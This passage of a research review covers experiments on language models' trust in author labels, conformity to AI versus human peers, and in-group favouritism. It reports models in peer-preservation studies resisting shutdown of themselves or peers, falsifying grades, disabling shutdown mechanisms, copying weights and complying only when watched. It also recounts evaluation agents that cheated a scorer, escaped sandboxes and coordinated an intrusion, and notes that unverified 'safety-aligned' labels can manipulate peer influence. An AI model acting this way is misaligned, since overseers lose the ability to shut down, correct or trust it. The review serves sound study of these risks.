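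Honest labels probably wouldn't remove the models' preference for machine-written product pitches. The selectors in Laurito and colleagues' experiment chose GPT-4's unlabeled pitches 89% of the time, or odds of about 8 to 1. Suppose honest labels favored the human seller as strongly as labels did with GPT-4o on stories, where the story labeled as human won 58% of the time, or odds of 1.4 to 1. Dividing 8.1 by 1.4 gives the machine pitch odds of about 5.9 to 1, so it would still win about 85% of the time. Even with Gemma's much larger label effect, it would win about 75% of the time. These estimates are rough because they combine different models and tasks and assume that the two effects on the odds multiply.

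A false label is the greater danger because most of these judges would treat an AI adversary more favorably if it posed as a human, which takes only one sentence.

### Do judges look at the label more than the content?

Sun and colleagues also examined attention, the weights a model gives to earlier parts of its input as it produces each new token. They report that open models gave more attention per token to the label than to the answer, especially when the label was human. For example, if a five-token label receives 5% of the attention and a 200-token answer receives 40%, the label gets 1% per token and the answer 0.2%, even though the answer gets eight times as much attention in total.

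The result doesn't show that the models ignored the content, and Sun and colleagues caution that attention correlates with a judgment but doesn't explain it. The ratings themselves are better evidence that the label matters. The models' scores were also less certain under the AI label, with probability spread more evenly over the five possible ratings.

People in the study looked at the answer itself longer and more often when it was labeled as AI-written, and looked more at the label when it said the author was human. Someone trying to protect a model's judgment from the label's influence might want to copy the closer attention to the answer.

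### When the text can be checked

It is reasonable for readers who can't check the medicine in a health answer to consider who wrote it, but authorship should matter less when judging reasoning that is fully visible on the page. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) tested whether author labels affect such judgments. They used comments on news stories, and half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the comments' logic from 1 to 5 under five conditions: a human author, an AI, a human with AI assistance, an AI with human assistance, or no stated author. The 505 people in the study each saw only one condition.

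People rated fallacious comments 2.40 on average with no author stated and 2.53 under the AI label, but 3.35 under the human label. The label had a small overall effect on the models' ratings, and no two conditions differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Both studies included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judges, and in Sun and colleagues' study these two models trusted answers more under the human label, so newer models can't explain why the studies disagree. The more likely explanation is that Nahar and colleagues asked about an argument's logic, while Sun and colleagues asked about trust.

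A model that resists author labels isn't necessarily a good judge of arguments. Gemini rated sound comments 1.24 points higher than fallacious ones, GPT-5.2 rated them 0.70 higher, and Claude 0.66. People who saw no author rated them about 1.4 points higher, a larger gap than any of the models showed, but that gap shrank to about 0.5 when the comments were labeled as human-written.

### Human experts and algorithms as advisers

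A model may also have to decide whose advice to follow. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) adapted two studies of *algorithm aversion*, people's tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it outperforms a person. In mid-2024, they asked eight models to rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm, from 1 to 100, on 27 tasks such as diagnosing a disease or recommending a film. Every model rated the human higher, by 5 to 31 points on average. Calling the algorithm an "LLM agent" widened the gap, and calling it an "expert algorithm" narrowed it.

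The researchers then had the models bet $100 on one of the two advisers after seeing ten past predictions from each and the outcomes. One adviser was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. This time the models leaned toward the algorithm. The researchers fitted a regression to the bets, and its coefficients give the chance that a model backed the better adviser on a typical task.

| Models | Better adviser is the human | Better adviser is the algorithm |
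| --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller, January 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger, January 2026 | 96% | 99.6% |

The smaller 2024 models usually bet on a failing algorithm over a reliable human expert. When the researchers presented both advisers as algorithms, the models showed no consistent preference, so the human and algorithm labels probably caused the earlier one.

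By January 2026, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 models mostly followed the track record, and their remaining lean toward the algorithm was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06). Their stated trust had also shifted. The average gap between the human and the algorithm was close to zero, and all six models rated the algorithm higher more often than the reverse. Results on labels can therefore reverse within two years, so the ranking of author types calls for caution because its judges were older models.

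The "algorithm" here is a forecasting tool with a track record, unlike a chatbot that takes part in a discussion. Soffer and colleagues found that models followed wrong answers from AI assistants more readily than wrong answers from humans, so a preference for human authors doesn't extend to every kind of source.

### Favor for AI as a subject

A model can also favor AI as a topic or a recommended solution, whoever wrote the text. This would help a human-written pitch for an AI company but not a chatbot's pitch for a bakery. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models 100 questions such as which five investment sectors were currently best. AI appeared in 75.18% of the lists, with an average rank of 1.23 when it appeared. It was in nearly all the lists of fields to study and startups to found, 61.45% of the career lists, and 41.45% of the investment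 lists.

These numbers show that AI is prominent in the models' answers, but not necessarily that the models are biased, because nobody knows how often a good adviser would name AI. The questions also asked for the "best" or "most promising" options at present, and the researchers cite concurrent work that found this wording makes models recommend AI more often.

For a firmer test, they had the models estimate salaries for 2,004 jobs in US government records, pairing AI jobs with others in the same occupation, state, industry and wage level. The models overestimated the AI jobs by 11.03% and the others by 3.51%, a difference of 7.52 percentage points. Replacing an ordinary job title with the matched AI title, with all other details fixed, raised the estimate by 10.17%. The recorded wages of the AI jobs were only 2.66% higher, so the excess is

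1.1017 / 1.0266 − 1 ≈ 7.3%.

The title clearly changes the estimate, but whether the estimate is too high depends on the benchmark. The records list the *prevailing wage*, a standard rate for an occupation and area, and employers may pay more than that. If they pay further above it for AI jobs than for other jobs, some of the 7.3% could reflect actual pay.

The third test avoids that problem. The models estimated how many degrees and other credentials a program had awarded in a year, and Trabelsi and colleagues compared AI programs with neighboring computing programs at similar institutions. Relative to the true counts, estimates for AI programs were 28.47% higher than those for the neighboring programs (95% interval 12.80% to 46.32%). If the models guessed a neighboring program's total correctly, they would estimate about 26 credentials for an AI program that awarded 20. The gap was 38.94%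 against computer science alone, though that comparison used only 84 yearly records. All 11 models leaned toward AI in both the salary and the degree estimates, so a user who asked a second model would probably get estimates tilted the same way.

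## Agreement with AI peers and with human peers

Information about a text's author can change how a model judges the text. When a model sees the views of a group of peers, the number who agree may also influence it. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how groups put pressure on people to agree, and the experiments on language models copy their methods.

### The human studies

Solomon Asch seated a student among actors and had everyone say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People who judged alone almost never got it wrong. On some trials every actor gave the same wrong answer, and the students went along about 32% of the time. When one actor gave the right answer, the rate fell to about 5.5%.

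Other estimates of the main effect differ somewhat. *The power of social influence*, a replication study, puts Asch's conformity rate at 36.8% for 123 participants and cites a review of 44 close replications, in which the average was 25%. *Manufacturing Pessimism* points out that about 68% of the answers on the critical trials were independent, although writers often use these figures to argue that independent judgment is fragile.

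In *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are* (Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues, 1990), the participants were psychology students, and the actors posed either as fellow psychology students (the *in-group*) or as students of ancient history (the *out-group*). Participants who answered in public followed the in-group's wrong answer 58% of the time and the out-group's 8%.

Soffer and colleagues, whose experiment with language models follows this one, compare both figures with a neutral rate of 32%. That rate is probably Asch's, since the 1990 study seems to have had no group with unlabeled actors. The online summary *Abrams et al (1990)* describes four groups formed from two variables, one of which was the actors' subject. The 50-point gap between the in-group and the out-group doesn't depend on the neutral rate.

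### Seven peers with the same wrong answer

Soffer and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, on nine tasks. The tasks were a text version of Asch's line test that used rows of equals signs as lines; five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly on science; and three logic puzzles of increasing size.

Each model first answered a question alone, and the researchers kept only the questions it got right. They then asked the question again in a fresh conversation, this time listing the answers of seven earlier participants, who all gave the same wrong letter without reasons. The model had to reply with only a letter. The conformity rate is the share of these trials in which the model gave the majority's wrong answer. Each combination of model, task and condition had 100 trials.

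The seven peers were lines of text that the researchers had written, so every model faced the same pressure. The researchers added a sentence to the instructions saying which group the model belonged to, and labeled each peer with its group. They used three pairs of groups: AI assistants and human participants, the model's own family and GPT models, and a meaningless Group Blue and Group Green. Without labels, the conformity rate was 13.3%.

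| Groups | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% | 5.6 |
| Own model family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% | 9.5 |
| Group Blue and Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% | 12.2 |

Conformity was 4.2 points higher when the seven peers were labeled as AI assistants than when they were unlabeled, a statistically significant increase. It was 1.4 points lower when they were labeled as humans, which could be chance. The evidence is stronger for the direct comparison, in which conformity was 5.6 points higher with AI assistants than with humans (95% interval 3.4 to 7.8). This means that out of every 18 questions a model could answer correctly alone, it conformed on about one more with AI assistants than with humans.

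The study's title, *LLMs Trust Their Own*, suggests that models especially trust other AIs, and Soffer and colleagues write that the AI–human boundary produces the strongest in-group favoritism. The figures support this only weakly. The boost from a model's own group was 4.2 points for AI assistants and 3.1 for each of the other two divisions, and each estimate could be off by about three points. The response to a human majority differs more clearly. Models heavily discounted the other two out-groups but hardly discounted human participants, so the gap between AI and human peers was the smallest of the three.

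Other researchers have found in-group effects with different kinds of groups. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) gave agents personas and had each choose between a peer with a similar persona and one with a dissimilar persona. Soffer and colleagues cite this work as evidence that agents more often adopt wrong answers from sources that resemble them.

### One correct answer

In Asch's experiments, most participants stopped conforming when a single person gave the right answer. But changing one of the seven unlabeled answers to the correct one left the models' average conformity rate about the same, at 14.1%. The four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points less, while five smaller ones conformed more. Small and medium models mostly kept giving the wrong answer until correct answers nearly outnumbered wrong ones.

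Labels made the results stranger. The table gives conformity rates for the AI and human groups when models answered immediately and when they wrote out their reasoning first.

| Peers | Immediate answer | Reasoning first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven AI assistants, all wrong | 17.4% | 8.1% |
| Six AI assistants wrong, one AI assistant right | 16.9% | 6.7% |
| Six AI assistants wrong, one human right | 20.0% | 6.9% |
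| Seven humans, all wrong | 11.8% | 7.4% |
| Six humans wrong, one human right | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| Six humans wrong, one AI assistant right | 10.2% | 5.1% |

When a human gave the correct answer against six AI assistants, models that answered immediately were more likely to side with the AI assistants than when no human spoke. The increase was 2.5 points and barely significant (p = 0.045), and the researchers didn't correct for the many tests they ran. But a correct outsider also raised conformity when the groups were model families (5.2 points) or colors (6.1 points), so the effect probably isn't due to chance.

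The researchers conclude that models take the ally's group into account when they respond to the majority. One possible explanation is that a lone outsider puts both labels in the list, which makes the contrast between the model's own group and the other visible. That contrast is missing when all seven peers carry the same label. The experiment wasn't designed to test this explanation.

The result matters where people give their views alongside several AI agents. Suppose three AI reviewers approve a change to a company's software, a human reviewer correctly objects, and an AI agent decides which comments to act on. The objection could make the agent slightly more confident in the AI reviewers.

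### What reasoning removes

Asking models to explain their reasoning before answering cut conformity to an unlabeled majority from 13.3% to 6.7%. It also removed the perverse effect of the human ally, whose correct answer now lowered conformity to the AI majority by 1.2 points.

Soffer and colleagues report that reasoning suppresses most effects of group identity, because most shifts away from the unlabeled rate stop being significant. Direct comparisons between majorities are more mixed. With reasoning, the gap between AI and human majorities fell from 5.6 points to 0.8, which is indistinguishable from zero. But models still followed majorities from their own family significantly more often than GPT majorities (by 3.3 points), and majorities of their own color significantly more often than those of the other color (by 3.2 points).

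Reasoning may not be a dependable safeguard. It takes time and money, and a company that limits it to save either would bring the effect back without noticing. The researchers also cite evidence that reasoning makes models less willing to accept a *correct* majority, so models that reason may conform less partly because they are more reluctant to change an answer in general.

### Why a human majority isn't discounted

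Models discounted Group Green and the GPT models but not human participants. If models discounted every out-group, they should have discounted humans too. Soffer and colleagues offer two explanations for why they didn't.

Developers train chatbots to take human input seriously, and this deference might cancel out the lower weight that outsiders' views usually get. However, the researchers note that a model trained to agree with people should follow human majorities the most, and the models followed AI majorities the most.

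The other possibility is that models already assume unlabeled participants are human, since participants in studies usually are. They would then treat a human majority and an unlabeled one alike, which would explain why the two rates were about equal. If so, the experiment has no neutral condition. It shows that models follow AI peers more than human ones, but not whether they favor the AI peers or discount the humans.

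The AI label might also work as a hint about accuracy. Most of the questions were about science or logic, and a model might reasonably treat an AI assistant's answers to them as more reliable than an unnamed human participant's. This can't fully explain the effect, because the label "Group Blue" gives no such hint and raised conformity almost as much. To measure the hint's effect, researchers could label the peers as AI or human without telling the model which group it belongs to. Soffer and colleagues ran that test only for safety credentials, not for the AI and human labels.

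### Sharing points with agents and with people

*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) adapts a classic psychology task in which people divide rewards between members of arbitrary groups. The experiment helps to separate the explanations because its neutral point doesn't depend on whether a model treats an unlabeled peer as human or AI.

The simulation had 64 agents, each playing a student at the same school. In one setting, the researchers split them into two equal groups. In the other, all 64 formed one group, and the researchers told each agent that the other group was all human. An agent divided points between two students by picking one of 13 columns in a table. In one version of the table, column 1 gave 18 points to the first student and 6 to the second, and column 7 gave 12 to each. An agent that consistently picked low columns when the first student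 belonged to its own group was favoring that group.

The researchers varied what had to be given up for this favoritism. The table shows the average column when one student came from the agent's group and the other didn't.

| Loss to the outsider for each point the insider gains | Other group is agents | Other group is humans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 points | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| 1 point | 4.17 | 6.72 |
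| Half a point | 2.84 | 6.95 |

When both students came from the same group, the average column chosen was between 6.4 and 7.1, close to an even split. The bias against another group of agents was large. In the one-for-one version, the average choice of column 4.17 gave the insider about 14.8 points and the outsider 9.2. Agents favored their own group even when each point it gained took two from the other group, and the bias grew over repeated rounds.

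When the other group was human, the bias disappeared, and agents gave people about as much as they gave each other. This is close to the opposite of what the title suggests. The agents treated people as an out-group only after an attack made them falsely believe that the people weren't human.

This gives some support to the deference explanation, since here the bias against outsiders disappears when the outsiders are people. Wang and colleagues attribute this change to a learned norm about how to treat humans that applies only when an agent believes it is dealing with one. But a model could be fair to people without trusting their answers, or the reverse.

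### Labels matter less when favoritism costs something

The agents in that simulation lost nothing by favoring their own group, because they were dividing other students' points. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested whether having nothing to lose inflates the bias. Chen placed agents in small societies with arbitrary team names and had them divide ten points between a teammate and an outsider. In one version, the agent could also keep points for itself. Chen measured favoritism as the teammate's points minus the outsider's.

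Chen also gave agents invented histories of ten earlier rounds, in which the agent's team favored either its own members or the other team. The table shows results for five of the 18 models. The label columns show how much favoritism a team label adds when the agent has no history. The history columns show total favoritism when the agent could keep points.

| Model | Label, sharing is free | Label, agent can keep points | History of favoring own team | History of favoring the other team |
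| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 6.0 | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 9.0 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.7 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | −3.2 |

Among the models that showed a strong label effect when sharing was free, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 when points were at stake. The three newest models in the table showed almost no label effect in either version. Wang and colleagues' simulation therefore probably overestimates the bias between groups of agents that have something to lose.

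Observed behavior had a much stronger effect. Astra split points evenly whenever it played from the start, but it favored its own team by 5.6 points after reading a history in which the teams had favored themselves. Chen concludes that group favoritism in these agents is conformity to what they have seen their group do. When an individual's record conflicted with the team's, most of the stronger models followed the individual's, while the four smallest OpenAI models followed the team's.

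None of Chen's teams separated AIs from humans, and some effect sizes changed a lot with the prompt's wording. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that a label such as "AI assistant" alone would influence the newest models as much as it influenced the open models Soffer and colleagues tested, which have at most 72 billion parameters.

### Experts outrank AI peers

The preference reverses when human peers are given a stronger description than "human participant". In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three collections and told them that friends, experts or other LLMs had all given the same answer, which was right half the time. In another experiment, one human and one LLM gave the model conflicting answers, and the researchers looked at the cases in which the model changed the answer it had given alone.

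| Questions | Followed nine wrong experts | Followed nine wrong LLMs | Changes that went to an expert over an LLM | Changes that went to a friend over an LLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% | 91% | 40% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% | 95% | 38% |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% | 81% | 28% |

Models followed wrong experts far more often than wrong LLMs, by 20 to 25 points. Nine friends had about the same influence as nine LLMs, within two points. But when a friend and an LLM disagreed, the models that changed their answers tended to move toward the LLM. (They changed only 4% to 13% of their answers in this experiment.)

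Unlike Soffer and colleagues, Bajaj and Tiganj included questions that a model would have gotten wrong on its own, so their rates overstate how often peers misled it. The overstatement is largest for the moral questions, where unaided accuracy was as low as 62%. It affects every source alike, so it does not explain the gap between experts and LLMs.

*When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) found that an expert label also has an effect when the source gives reasons. The paper attached the same two-sentence rationale to an anonymous source and to an expert one.

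Claims about AI peers can affect conformity just as strongly. When Soffer and colleagues labeled a majority that gave the wrong answer as "safety-aligned" or "safety-audited" systems, without stating the model's own status, conformity averaged 19.6%, compared with 6.2% for majorities without the credential. When the model also had the credential and the only peer with the right answer lacked it, conformity reached 35.8%, above the 32% that Asch found in people. One unverified sentence was enough to establish the credential, so anyone who can write a peer's label can claim it for that peer.

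### How much a changed quiz answer tells us

Yielding to seven peers can be sensible. Suppose a model is 95% sure that the answer to a four-option question is A and divides the remaining 5% equally among the others, so its odds for A over B are 57 to 1. Suppose each peer is right 70% of the time and picks each wrong option 10% of the time. One peer who says B makes B seven times as likely relative to A, which still leaves odds of about 8 to 1 for A. Seven independent peers who all say B make it 7⁷, or about 820,000, times as likely relative to A, so the sensible answer is B.

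If the seven peers are copies of one model that always agree, they count as one peer, and the model should stick with A. Someone who knows only that the peers are AI assistants has more reason to suspect this than if they were people, since different models often make the same mistakes. Models should therefore give a unanimous AI group less weight than an equally accurate human group, but the models tested without reasoning gave it more.

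Some of the measured conformity also involves correct answers that the model only guessed. If a model knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest among four options, it gets another 15% right by luck. Those lucky guesses make up 27% of its correct answers (15 of every 55), and abandoning one counts as conformity in the experiment. This fits the finding that models conform most on the tasks they find hardest. It can't easily explain why the AI label matters, because the model makes lucky guesses whichever label the peers carry.

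The 5.6-point gap is therefore good evidence that an AI label can change a model's answer when the model can't check the answer and has no room to reason. It is much weaker evidence about a model that can run a test, look something up or ask a peer for its reasons, since Soffer and colleagues allowed none of these. Each trial also lasted a single round, while real groups of agents can talk for much longer, like those that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Following the majority harmed no one, so the experiment can't show whether a model would yield as readily when the wrong answer would hurt its user.

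Soffer and colleagues recommend that each agent in a multi-agent system commit to an answer before it sees any other agent's answer. Labels can't influence those first answers, and a person or program can combine them based on the evidence each agent offers.

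## Protecting other models and appeals to shared machine identity

Seven AI assistants that agree on a wrong answer put pressure on a model without asking it for anything. An adversarial agent could ask. It might write to the agent guarding a company's servers that they are both AIs, that the staff will delete one of them tonight, and that only the guard can prevent it. The worry about such messages rests on three premises:

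1. A model counts other AI systems as its own group.
2. Belonging to the same group gives the model a reason to help.
3. That reason can outweigh the model's duty to the people it works for.

All three premises have to hold. If a model would help anyone in trouble, a reminder that the sender is an AI adds nothing. If it favors other AIs only in small matters, it will still follow its instructions when they conflict with helping another AI. The peer-preservation experiments bear most directly on the third premise, because models in those experiments broke their instructions and another model benefited.

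### What models did when a task would end another model

Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz ran the main study, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*. They gave a model office tasks in which following the instructions would lead to another model's shutdown. In one scenario, it had to grade a financial report under company rules. The data showed steady losses, so an honest grade was a C, which triggered the shutdown. In another, it had to clear files from a server that also held the other model's *weights*, the learned numbers that define it.

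The model received a record of how well it had worked with its peer, in a company file or a summary in its memory, but no instruction to protect the peer. The record included a trust score of 9.5 out of ten for a cooperative peer, 5.2 for a mixed one and 2.1 for an uncooperative one.

The researchers counted four kinds of misbehavior: distorting an evaluation, disabling a shutdown mechanism, copying weights to another server, and complying only when the model expected monitoring. All eight models protected peers in at least some of these ways, at rates of up to 99%. The models were from OpenAI (GPT-5.2), Google (Gemini 3 Flash and Pro), Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5) and three Chinese companies (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7).

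Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reported some per-model rates from an earlier version of the study, which covered seven of the eight models. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a cooperative peer in 99.7% of trials. Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97% of trials, though that is the rate in the setting where it was highest, and the typical rate may be much lower. Gemini 3 Pro was also the only model Kahn named as showing all four kinds of misbehavior. All seven models protected uncooperative peers to some degree, but significantly less than cooperative ones.

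Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly acted openly. It refused tasks that would shut down a peer, called them "unethical" and "harmful", and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the shutdown. An open refusal still hinders people who want to switch a system off, but unlike a manager who receives a falsified grade, they know that the job isn't done.

The presence of a peer also changed how models responded to their own shutdown. Rundong Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, found the same effect in a separate experiment on four models. The table shows how often a model resisted its own shutdown.

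| Model | Experiment | No peer mentioned | Peer mentioned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Berkeley and Santa Cruz | 1% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | Yang | 1% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yang | 2% | 83% |

In one of the Berkeley trials, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its peer would "lose its partner" if it were gone. Yang sorted the four models' behavior into three profiles: overriding the instruction, refusing on principle and complying fully. Since at least one model complied, not every model protects its peers in every setup.

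These results support part of the third premise, because something in the scenarios outweighed the users' instructions. But the instruction the models broke was always about a shutdown, and it came from people at a fictional company that lost little when a model ignored them. The scenarios don't show whether a model would expose a customer's data or approve a dangerous change to save a peer.

### How stable the rates are

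*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication from 2026, repeated the scenarios with five of the models. Most trends went in the same direction, including the stronger protection of cooperative peers. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the published rates, but Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers also got results that differed from the published ones when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with their own setup unchanged. The replicators suspect Google changed something behind the service, which outsiders can't check.

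Reasoning doesn't reliably reduce conformity. It roughly halved conformity to a wrong majority in Soffer and colleagues' experiment. In the replication, more reasoning lowered conformity for GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, raised it for Gemini 3 Flash and had no consistent effect on the newer Kimi K3.

Some of the measured protection may be error. The replicators report tampering and copying as simple shares of trials, so a model that moves the wrong file by mistake counts as having rescued its peer. They tested five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, and found that the smaller models tended to misbehave more. The peer's record only occasionally made a difference in this family. The smallest model opened the record in only about 46% of runs, which rose to 99% after the replicators added a reminder. A model that copies its peer's files without having read about the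 peer is probably not acting out of loyalty.

Mistakes don't explain the stronger models' misbehavior well. According to a classifier applied to Kimi K2.5's written reasoning, the model noted the conflict with its instructions and gave a reason for going ahead in 99% of the runs where it misbehaved, so it hadn't misread the task. The reasons models give aren't always the real cause, though, since the judges swayed by author labels almost never mentioned the labels in their explanations.

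### Why a model might protect a peer

Critics objected to the name "peer-preservation" because it suggests a motive. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) quotes Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute, who thinks it is more robust to say that "models are just doing weird things". Yujin Potter, who co-wrote the study, replied that the team had never claimed that the models were genuinely motivated and that the name describes an outcome. The article quotes no response from the companies that made the models.

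In *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026), the researchers suggest a general aversion to harming other agents as one explanation and, more tentatively, "something resembling AI solidarity" as another. Kahn adds role-play, patterns copied from training data and an idea of harm that safety training has made too broad. Only solidarity would support the second premise, that belonging to the same group is itself a reason to help.

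The direct way to test for solidarity is to replace the AI peer with a person. When Kahn's article appeared in April 2026, Dawn Song, who led the research, said her team hadn't yet studied whether models would do the same to save a human employee's job. The replicators then tested this by keeping the record of past cooperation and telling the model that a low score would get a human colleague fired. Across four models, the rate of misbehavior didn't differ significantly between the human and AI versions. The models distinguished the two, since a second model that read only their reports identified the human as a person in at least 99.8% of cases and the AI as an AI in at least 95.7%.

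How small a difference could this test have missed? The post gives 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and peer record in its text, and 100 in its table of settings. For two rates near 50%, the 95% margin on their difference with 50 runs each is

1.96 × √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) ≈ 0.20,

or 20 percentage points, and with 100 runs it is about 14. The test therefore makes a large extra loyalty to AI systems unlikely, but a single model could still favor AI peers by ten points without anyone noticing. The replicators also used only the version in which the model reads about its peer in a memory summary.

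The other explanations predict different patterns, and the evidence separates some of them.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What researchers found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loyalty to AI systems | AI peers get more protection than people | No significant difference in four models |
| Reciprocity | Cooperative peers get more protection, uncooperative ones get none | Cooperative peers got more, but uncooperative ones got some |
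| Reluctance to harm or end anyone | People and AI peers get similar protection, whatever their record | Similar for both, but the record mattered |
| Role-play or cues in the scenario | Protection falls when the cues go or the setting looks real | Partly tested, with no clear answer |
| Overstretched safety training | Protection grows as developers add safety training | Roughly constant across the later training stages of one small model |

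A general reluctance to harm others, combined with some reciprocity, fits the results best. A model that won't harm anyone, and is more protective of those who have helped it, would produce every result in the first three rows. It would also behave much as people do. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai told Axios that the findings didn't surprise him, because people are protective by default and models learn from what people write.

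Role-play is harder to rule out. Critics point out that the models may have recognized a simulated environment, and Anthropic has found that its models can tell when they are being tested. Prompt design can also produce this kind of behavior. According to Kahn, Google DeepMind researchers found in March 2026 that the scheming in earlier tests of *self*-preservation came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of reaching the goal, and that the risk fell to almost nothing without that language.

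Song answers that her team's prompts contained no such language. The scenarios still included another cue, a file that scored the relationship between two models out of ten, which few real companies would keep. A model that has read many stories could infer from the file that the relationship will matter. To make the setting more realistic, the team also ran the weight-copying scenarios in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, tools that companies use to build agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still copied weights frequently. However, these runs kept the same story about the doomed peer.

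The evidence on safety training comes from OLMo 3 7B, a small open model whose developer publishes versions from successive training stages. The replicators tested it after it had learned to follow example answers, after it had learned from people's or models' preferences between answers, and in its final form. The summed rate of misbehavior was 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 points, so the later stages neither created nor removed the behavior, but they did change its form. Copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 points, while behaving well only under monitoring rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A developer that tracked only copied weights would have thought the problem was mostly solved. One small model is limited evidence, and the comparison excludes the earliest stage because that version can't use tools.

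If the reluctance is general, the replicators' result is only partly reassuring. It undercuts the idea that models side with each other against people, but it also means that they protect a piece of software about as much as a person's job. The replicators ask whether models give other agents too much moral standing. To exploit this, an adversary needs a story in which someone, not necessarily an AI, will come to harm.

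### Whether "AI" is a group that models belong to

The first premise has some support from the conformity experiments, where models followed AI peers more readily than human ones. But Soffer and colleagues wrote the shared identity into the prompt with the phrase "AI assistants like you", and the label "Group Blue" worked almost as well. The result is therefore weak evidence that models have a sense of belonging among machines without being prompted. The agents that divided points also didn't give people less than their fair share, and a team label had little effect on the newest models Chen tested.

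An identity that anyone can assign may be more useful to an adversary than a fixed one, because the adversary could write a message defining a group that includes the reader, such as "the agents on this server" or "everyone who has to finish by midnight". Even if the newest models follow a group label in their own instructions, they may not accept one from a stranger, since they have more reason to trust their instructions.

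### The agents that called themselves "the swarm"

The most striking case of agents acting as a group outside designed experiments came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents were running in separate sandboxes that were supposed to keep them apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents coordinated for days on an unauthorized message board. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

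According to Soffer and colleagues, who draw on the published investigations, the agents called themselves "the swarm" or "the collective". They put strong pressure on each other to follow the norms that emerged, even treating it as brave to die for the group. TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals more on Hugging Face AI hack incident* adds that the message board changed some agents' reasoning and made them more likely to take risks.

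The agents named their group, helped its members and ignored their instructions, which fits the shared-identity argument, but the group was much narrower than "AI". Its members faced the same evaluation, and a trick that worked for one could work for the rest. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, writes that the agents found a universal way to cheat the test within four hours and then spent days on joint efforts to make the scorer accept the cheating. Their common interest in passing the test could explain this cooperation without a shared identity as machines.

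OpenAI attributes the incident primarily to one highly capable internal model running under reduced safeguards. Many of the agents were therefore probably copies of the same model, and copies given the same task tend to reach the same conclusions even if they have no loyalty to each other. Their vocabulary may also be weak evidence of loyalty. "Swarm" is an ordinary term for a system of many agents, and a model in one can learn the word from its training data.

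Talk of dying for the collective is harder to dismiss, since a willingness to sacrifice suggests loyalty rather than convenience. But it is unclear what an agent gives up when its run ends early, because the run was going to end anyway. If the agent wants the group's cheat to succeed, ending early may not set back that goal. Stronger evidence of loyalty would be an agent accepting a worse score on its own task to help another, or helping an AI system from outside the evaluation.

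At least one agent put its own judgment ahead of the group's. In reasoning quoted in Wijk and colleagues' report, it suspected that another agent had uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face and decided not to take part, although both were AIs with the same task and probably the same training.

The evidence is limited in part because the three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and OpenAI redacted parts of what they wrote. They state that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. The agents' messages are also not a controlled test of why they cooperated, because nobody ran the same 1,200 agents without the board, or with a board on which no one had named the group.

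There is little comparable evidence from everyday use. Rogelberg cites a report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that examined 180,000 transcripts of people's interactions with AI systems from October 2025 to March 2026. The think tank found 698 cases of AI systems acting against users' intentions or taking deceptive or covert action, or about one per 260 transcripts. Rogelberg gives no separate figure for models that protected other models.

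### What platforms for AI agents could show

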